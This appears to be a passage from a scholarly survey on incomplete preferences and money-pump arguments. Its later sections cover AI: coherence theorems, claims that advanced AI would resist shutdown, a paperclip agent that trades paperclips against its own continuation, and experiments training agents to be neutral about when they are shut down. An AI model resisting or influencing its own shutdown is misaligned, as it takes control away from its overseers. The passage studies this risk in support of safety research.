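| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that the poison and a fruit are swapped, so the agent is indifferent between each gamble and the next and, by transitivity, between gambles 1 and 4. Those two gambles have the same outcome in state 3, so the agent must be indifferent to swapping the apple and the orange between states 1 and 2. It is therefore indifferent to swapping the contents of the left-hand box. After the swap, the right-hand box contains the same fruit as the left-hand box, plus a dollar, whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the agent must prefer the right-hand box.

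A critic can object that the premise about poison is very close to stochastic dominance. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the premise applies only where one outcome is better in every respect, and that denying it would mean giving up almost all reasoning from probabilities.

In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman gives a separate reason to reject statewise maximality. In a version of the example that uses fruit, one gamble loses four apples on heads and wins four on tails, while another loses two oranges on heads and wins four on tails. To someone who values each extra apple or orange equally and is neutral about risk, the apple gamble is worth nothing and the orange gamble is worth one orange, so they should prefer the orange gamble. But compared with the apple gamble, it leaves them with four more apples and two fewer oranges on heads, and four fewer apples and four more oranges on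 tails. If they have a preference gap between the two outcomes on heads and between the two on tails, statewise maximality allows them to have no preference between the gambles. This counts strongly against it, since each gamble involves only one kind of fruit and is easy to evaluate alone.

### A gamble between two exchanges

An agent with preference gaps can accept stochastic dominance and still face a harder problem. Suppose it can either gain two apples and lose an orange, or gain two oranges and lose an apple. It is undecided about how much an orange is worth, with values ranging from a third of an apple to three apples. The table gives the value, in apples, of each exchange and of a fair coin toss between them.

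| An orange is worth | +2 apples, −1 orange | −1 apple, +2 oranges | Coin toss between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 of an apple | 5/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 apple | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 apples | −1 | 5 | 2 |

The agent has a gap between each exchange and keeping what it has. But if an orange is worth r apples, the coin toss is worth

½(2 − r) + ½(2r − 1) = (1 + r)/2

apples, which is positive at every rate. An agent that prefers whatever is better at all its exchange rates must therefore prefer the coin toss to no exchange, although it does not prefer either of the possible results.

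This violates what Lederman calls Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent who prefers G to H must prefer some possible outcome of G to some possible outcome of H. When preferences are complete, every plausible theory satisfies this principle. Lederman finds violations bizarre in someone who neither likes nor dislikes gambling for its own sake. Such a person could be unable to decide among the two exchanges and no exchange, yet clearly prefer tossing a coin to determine which exchange to make.

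One could object to the argument's use of averages. A coin toss between gaining two of each fruit and losing one of each has the same average result, but its good and bad results are easy to compare. Lederman therefore derives the preference for the gamble from two weaker premises. The first is that a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between a gamble that varies only one fruit and that gamble's average result. The second is Independence, the principle that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, at the same odds, never changes how they compare.

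1. The agent is indifferent between no change and a fair coin toss that wins or loses two apples. The same goes for oranges.
2. By Independence, it is indifferent between no change and an equal chance of +2 apples, −2 apples, +2 oranges and −2 oranges.
3. Now add two oranges to the result that loses apples, and two apples to the result that loses oranges. The agent prefers this improved gamble to no change.
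4. Two of the four results now gain two oranges, and they change the number of apples by 0 or −2. Together they are worth −1 apple and +2 oranges. The other two are worth +2 apples and −1 orange.
5. By Independence again, the improved gamble is exactly as good as the coin toss between the two exchanges. The agent must therefore prefer that coin toss to no change.

So if an agent has both of these gaps, its preferences cannot satisfy all of Independence, Negative Dominance and the premise about single-fruit gambles. Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that the conflict arises even if the agent is not neutral about risk and does not value every extra fruit equally. It is enough, roughly, that each gamble on one fruit is exactly as good as some sure amount of that fruit, and that for each amount in between, some gamble is exactly as good.

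### What a defender of gaps can give up

A defender of preference gaps can keep Independence and reject Negative Dominance. This is the conservative choice, because economists already have a well-developed theory of agents with several utility functions, and such agents satisfy Independence. Francis and Gustafsson support rejecting Negative Dominance with an example about jobs. One option is a job that pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. The other is an even gamble between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and a job with $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse in both respects, so a person may prefer the sure job to the gamble without preferring it to either possible result.

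The example is persuasive, but it relies on averaging salary and vacation separately, and Lederman worried that averages don't show how the two go together. Lederman also wants an explanation of why a rational person must care about something besides how a gamble's prizes compare. Isaac Levi's theory provides one. At every exchange rate, at least one of the exchanges is better than no exchange, so Levi's rule excludes no exchange when all three options are available, and a preference for the coin toss is unsurprising. But the theory also implies that the agent may refuse each exchange when it is the only one offered, yet may not refuse both when they are offered together. Lederman finds this implausible.

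A defender can instead keep Negative Dominance and give up Independence. Gustafsson's money pump for the full version of Independence assumes completeness, so it does not rule this out. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with stochastic dominance and with valuing a gamble at its average whenever the agent can compare all its possible results. On this theory, the agent takes the right-hand box but need not gamble between the exchanges.

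The failure of Independence is hard to explain. People who defend Allais's preferences usually appeal to risk aversion, but they also consider risk neutrality permissible. Here, even a risk-neutral agent has to violate Independence. In Lederman's theory, such an agent can be indifferent between no change and each of two gambles, but not between no change and an even mixture of the two.

Giving up preference gaps would avoid the conflict. Lederman thinks the puzzle should make people somewhat, but not much, more confident that preferences must be complete. If someone knows that neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good, it is hard to see what reason they could have to form a preference between them. The argument for completeness is therefore only as strong as the case for thinking that, for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.

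### Better lives and better outcomes

Whether one outcome is better than another is a different question from whether an agent prefers it. Lederman's puzzle has a version for betterness, with achievement and happiness in place of the two goods. In *Share the Sugar* (2024), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears argue more directly that betterness is complete.

Suppose a life as an artist and a life as a banker are incomparable. One toss of a fair coin will decide the careers of two people, Patricia and Paul.

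| | Split lottery, heads | Split lottery, tails | Matched lottery, heads | Matched lottery, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patricia | Artist | Banker | Artist with a small raise | Banker |
| Paul | Banker | Artist | Artist | Banker |

Patricia has the same chance of each career in both lotteries, but she earns slightly more as an artist in the matched one. Paul's prospects are the same in both. A principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good implies that the matched lottery is better. It applies when each person is as likely to exist in one lottery as in the other. Under this principle, a lottery is better overall if it gives each person at least as good a chance of reaching any given quality of life, and gives someone a better chance.

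But Negative Dominance, applied to betterness, implies that the matched lottery is not better. Without the raise, an outcome with two artists or two bankers differs from one with an artist and a banker only in one person's career. If the careers are incomparable, so are these outcomes, and Tarsney and colleagues assume that a small enough improvement leaves them incomparable. No outcome of the matched lottery is then better than any outcome of the split one. The same conflict arises for views on which adding a person makes two populations incomparable, if never existing replaces the banker's life.

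A defender of incomparability could reject Personal Good, as some egalitarians do because it gives no weight to equality in how lives actually turn out. But Tarsney and colleagues see nothing in incomparability itself that would motivate this. They consider it more natural to replace Negative Dominance with a weaker principle, which requires the better lottery to have some better outcome under every acceptable way of completing the ranking. If a completion ranks art at least as high as banking, two artists with the raise are better than one of each, and if it ranks banking higher, two bankers are better. The coin toss between exchanges of fruit passes a similar test, since at every exchange rate at least one of the exchanges is better than no exchange.

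This reply is easiest for people who think that incomparability is indeterminacy between complete rankings. Someone who thinks it is a definite relation has to explain why those rankings matter. Defenders of gaps who accept statewise maximality would also have to give it up, because it entails Negative Dominance, which the reply rejects.

Tarsney and colleagues also point out that their two principles conflict in some infinite cases even without incomparability. Suppose that in state n there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 people with a welfare of 1 and 2ⁿ⁻¹ people with a welfare of −1, so total welfare is −1 in every state. The probabilities of the states can be set so that each possible person has a 2/3 chance of the good life if they exist. Swapping the good and bad lives cuts that chance to 1/3 but guarantees a total of +1. The original lottery is better according to Personal Good, but Negative Dominance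 rules out ranking it higher if total welfare measures how good an outcome is. Since at least one of the principles fails here, their conflict in the careers case is weaker evidence against incomparability than it would otherwise be.

Even if betterness is complete, it does not follow that preferences must be complete. A person may not know which career is better, or may care about things other than what is best. Personal Good is also hard to apply to one person's preferences about fruit. The principle is plausible because people have interests, which abstract dimensions of value lack, as Lederman notes.

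### Comparatives in ordinary language

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) defend completeness without appealing to choices or gambles. They argue that every comparative expression obeys the same logic. If we are told that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we can infer that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. They hold that this logic includes a principle they call Comparability: given any two things, each of which is at least as F as itself, one of the pair must be at least as F as the other. Requiring each to be at least as F as itself excludes nonsensical comparisons, such as whether the number five is bluer than a song.

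Part of their case is that Comparability explains why certain inferences seem valid. If the soup is good and the salad is not, it seems to follow that the soup is better. Without Comparability, we can infer only that the salad is not at least as good as the soup, since anything at least as good as a good thing is also good. The two might still be incomparable.

The argument is mainly about words such as "better", but Dorr and colleagues extend it to "like at least as much" and "prefer more strongly". If they are right, a person who likes both apples and oranges, in the same sense of "like", must like one at least as much as the other, though it may be indeterminate which. That would make many ordinary descriptions of preference gaps false.

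The argument by Dorr and colleagues may not refute incomplete preferences in decision theory, because they allow people to give a comparative phrase a special meaning that does not obey the usual logic. Logicians, for instance, sometimes use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails", and many pairs of propositions do not entail each other in either direction. A decision theorist could similarly stipulate that an agent weakly prefers X to Y only when X ranks at least as high as Y on every utility function the agent has, and this relation can have gaps even if ordinary comparatives cannot.

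## Whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences

A capable AI system might lack complete preferences even if rationality requires them, just as capable people often fall short of what rationality requires. Conversely, ordinary training methods might remove preference gaps even if rationality allows them. Several writers on AI safety have nevertheless used the threat of exploitation to predict that advanced systems will maximize expected utility, and so have complete preferences. They often add that such systems would tend to acquire resources and resist being shut down.

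### Coherence theorems

The prediction that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences goes back to Steve Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). Omohundro argued that an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility, or else it will have "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for no benefit. A system that can modify itself would then have a reason to remove these vulnerabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote of a family of "coherence theorems" that support the same conclusion in different ways.

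In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley replied that none of the theorems people cite states this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an expected utility function represents an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It does not involve losses. Deriving the prediction from it requires a separate money-pump argument for each axiom, and Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

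The Complete Class theorem concerns losses in the form of dominated policies. A policy specifies an action for each possible observation, and one policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences over actions in each circumstance are complete and transitive, so it does not apply to an agent that cannot rank an apple against an orange.

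One commenter answered with a short theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch from one possible world to another, and never loses money overall on a series of switches that ends where it began. Then if it would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it would have to be paid to move from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. It is compatible with behaviour typical of a gap in preferences. For example, an agent that wants $3 to swap an apple for an orange, and $3 to swap back, loses no money by making both swaps.

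The commenter also argued that informal statements of theorems usually leave out some assumptions, and that critics had already noticed this omission. With the assumptions restored, the claim is that an agent with complete and transitive preferences maximizes expected utility if it avoids dominated policies. Thornley agreed that this is true, but the two still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Because the corrected claim assumes complete preferences, it gives no reason to expect that agents will have them.

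Another commenter suggested a weaker result, that an agent with transitive preferences and gaps acts as if it picks a utility function at random before a game and then plays by it. This fits the apple and orange trees but not every agent that uses maximality, because maximality can permit an option that isn't at the top of any of the agent's rankings, like the 40 cents offered alongside the two rain tickets. Levi's rule excludes such options, so it fits the suggestion better.

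The suggestion also depends on where a game begins, because an agent that picks a new function between the two offers of the single-souring pump can still buy back its own apple.

### The pressure to avoid losses

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that we can predict much about advanced AI from the threat of exploitation. According to Harris's summary of *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Bales rejects all three claims behind such a prediction: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected utility maximizer will do.

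Bales's objection to the link between exploitation and expected utility concerns continuity, not completeness. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a disaster whether the disaster's probability is one in ten or one in a trillion. This may be unwise, but it is not a sure loss, because paying lowers the risk. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model AI behaviour, though he does not defend this claim.

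The case for expecting AI to avoid exploitation is that developers, markets and AI systems themselves will put great effort into making AI competent, and that exploitable agents are less competent. Bales replies that protection from exploitation may not be worth much. A would-be exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and control something it wants. Someone in that position could often profit from better information or threats instead, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against either. Protection also takes effort that developers could spend on, for example, teaching the system about finance, and maximizing expected utility over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have cyclic preferences, yet such companies survive fierce competition.

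Bales mentions a further drawback for an AI system that designs its own successor. If the original has cyclic preferences, a successor with transitive ones must lack some of them, and may pay for things the original considers worse. This is less of a problem when the original has preferential gaps. A system undecided between apples and oranges has no preference against a successor that pays a dollar to swap an apple for an orange, as long as losing the dollar does not make the original prefer to keep the apple.

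Bales allows that competitive pressure may push AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in common situations where exploitation is a serious risk. But this pressure works by penalizing losses, and an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the losses in these money pumps by keeping to a plan or following DSM. Which solution training produces will depend on which is easier to learn.

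Knowing that a system maximizes expected utility would also tell us little unless we knew something about its utility function, because a utility function can fit even behaviour that seems to show cyclic preferences. For example, someone might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. A utility function can fit these trades if it ranks each item highest at the moment the person acquires it.

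Common training methods also give a reason to expect complete preferences, independent of money pumps. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, notes that developers often train agents in settings where the agent can always tell what state it is in and every action earns a numerical reward. In such settings there is always an optimal policy that never chooses at random. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that a single reward function presupposes completeness. Having the agent list the options that no other option beats on every objective is not a good alternative, because the list can include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, even though the first is clearly preferable.

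### Evidence from language models

Some evidence suggests that language models come closer to having complete preferences as they get larger. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models were less often indifferent between outcomes and had fewer intransitive preferences, and that a utility function predicted their choices more accurately. The paper treats decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, but the proxy is imperfect because a model that wavers between two options could be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap.

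Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether random noise around a single ranking could explain inconsistent choices. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from sets of 50 items, in several wordings and both orders. The models judged which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life.

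If a model's choices come from one ranking plus independent noise, and it chooses both X over Y and Y over Z at least half the time, then it should choose X over Z at least as often as it chooses X over Y or Y over Z. Nearly all the models violated this condition on nearly all the tasks by more than chance would explain. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

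A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. The table gives the effective number of rankings for some of the models, where 1 means a single ranking was enough.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

A model that picks a new ranking at random for each answer resembles an agent that, as some suggest, has gaps in its preferences and picks a utility function at random. But such a model can still be exploited. Suppose it is equally likely to use any of three rankings: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. It then chooses A over B two times out of three, and likewise B over C and C over A. If it starts with A and is offered the chance to trade A for C, then C for B, then pay a small fee to trade B back for A, and it picks a new ranking each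 time without looking ahead, it will make all three trades with probability 8/27, or about 30 percent. If it kept to one ranking, it would never make all three.

A model that needs several rankings does not necessarily have preference gaps either. GPT-OSS 20B needed about two rankings even for city populations, where there is a correct answer and nothing is incommensurable. Its inconsistency there must come from something else, such as conflicting or unreliable information.

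Other tests found more basic inconsistencies. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models choosing between investment portfolios behaved in some ways like textbook rational agents, but often gave identical portfolios different weights when their labels or positions changed. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping one item for the other. The models' answers violated this equality, with large, persistent discrepancies that no single utility function could reproduce.

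Models also tend to fill gaps in other people's preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked them to compare bundles that the ranking left incomparable. The models almost always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. They seldom said they were making an assumption. This concerns how models reason about someone else's preferences, so it does not show that their own are complete.

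### Gaps and shutdown

The dispute matters for AI safety because one proposal for keeping AI systems from resisting shutdown relies on gaps in their preferences. Thornley calls an agent's life up to shutdown a trajectory. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, any improvement to the long one will make the agent prefer it, which may give the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A sound money-pump argument would count against these agents' competence if they kept their gaps and suffered losses, or against their stability if they foresaw the losses and filled the gaps to avoid them.

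An agent can lose more here than in the fruit example, because it is supposed to lack a preference between trajectories of different lengths, however much one of them is improved. A myopic agent could trade a long trajectory with a hundred coins for a short one, and then trade that for a long trajectory with no coins.

Thornley answers that such an agent can make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers call this irrational, but he thinks that hardly matters to developers as long as they can train agents to do it. This is a good reply to the argument from decision-tree separability, which concerns what an agent ought to do. However, developers would then also have to train the agent to stick to its plans.

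Preferential gaps between trajectories also do not determine what an agent will do when it can only change the odds of being shut down. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants paperclips can either allow shutdown or give up a paperclip to raise its chance of running longer.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the longer trajectory | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Paperclips if the trajectory is short | 1 | 0 |
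| Paperclips if the trajectory is long | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that picked a utility function at random might pick one that counts paperclips, and would then resist shutdown. To exclude this, Thornley adds the principle that an agent with no preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to change their probabilities. For example, someone with no preference between ice cream flavours would not bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one. Thornley expects training to teach competent agents this principle. The agent then allows shutdown, because doing so gives it more paperclips at each possible trajectory length.

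With some further conditions, he shows that the agent will compare prospects by adding up their expected utilities at each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is. Allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. He also argues that a competent agent never completely rules out any length, so all its real choices are between prospects that cover the same lengths. Its preferences in deployment are therefore complete, so a money pump that relies on preference gaps has little to exploit.

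These agents still do not maximize expected utility, because they can violate independence. Suppose one prospect gives 10 coins if the trajectory is short and none if it is long, while another gives none if it is short and 9 if it is long. Both have a 10 percent chance of a short trajectory. The agent scores the first prospect 10 and the second 9, so it prefers the first. If each is then mixed at even odds with a third prospect, which never gives coins and is equally likely to be short or long, the scores become about 1.7 and 5.8, and the preference reverses. Money pumps that exploit violations of independence may therefore be a greater threat to a deployed agent than those that exploit incomplete preferences.

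### Training agents to have gaps

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested a way to train such agents. An agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays the same grid 32 times and earns less for choosing a run length it has already chosen often. Because it cannot remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to choose the run length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

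Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how evenly it chooses between lengths, and is 1 when it chooses between two lengths with equal probability. These are the scores in new environments for two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and for a small language model that answered questions about similar grids:

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, new training | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, new training |
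|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

The language model's result looks more like a preferential gap than indifference, because the model chose almost evenly between the longer and shorter trajectories even though the longer one was worth between 1 and 25 more, depending on the question.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also tested whether models would give something up to influence when they are shut down, a situation unlike those in training. After training, the average probability that they would fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. For both models, the share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the most likely response fell from more than half to at most 1 percent. This is encouraging, but probabilities of 0.30 and 0.23 are still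 far from zero.

These experiments test whether agents choose randomly between lengths, not whether they can resist a money pump. An agent that chooses at random at every step will pay to get its own apple back a quarter of the time. To avoid this, it would have to remember its plan or the options it has given up during a series of choices, even though training hides from it the choices it made in earlier rounds.

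In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the shutdown problem is as hard as its proponents think and objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. If pressing the button lets an agent collect 4 coins instead of 2, a neutral agent averages 3. If pressing it lets the agent collect 100 coins instead of 2, a neutral agent averages 51, while an ordinary agent gets 100. The usefulness score does not reflect this loss because it compares each run only with other runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. This objection differs from the money pump because the user loses out, but the agent does not suffer a sure loss by its own preferences.

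In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that AI systems should instead allow for gaps in people's preferences. Someone who has to choose repeatedly between options they cannot compare may choose differently each time. An assistant that assumes completeness will take them to be irrational and may be less willing to defer to them. The paper also proposes giving the instruction to shut down absolute priority over every other goal. This does not require the AI system to have gaps in its own preferences, but it violates continuity, the axiom for which Bales found no argument from sure losses.
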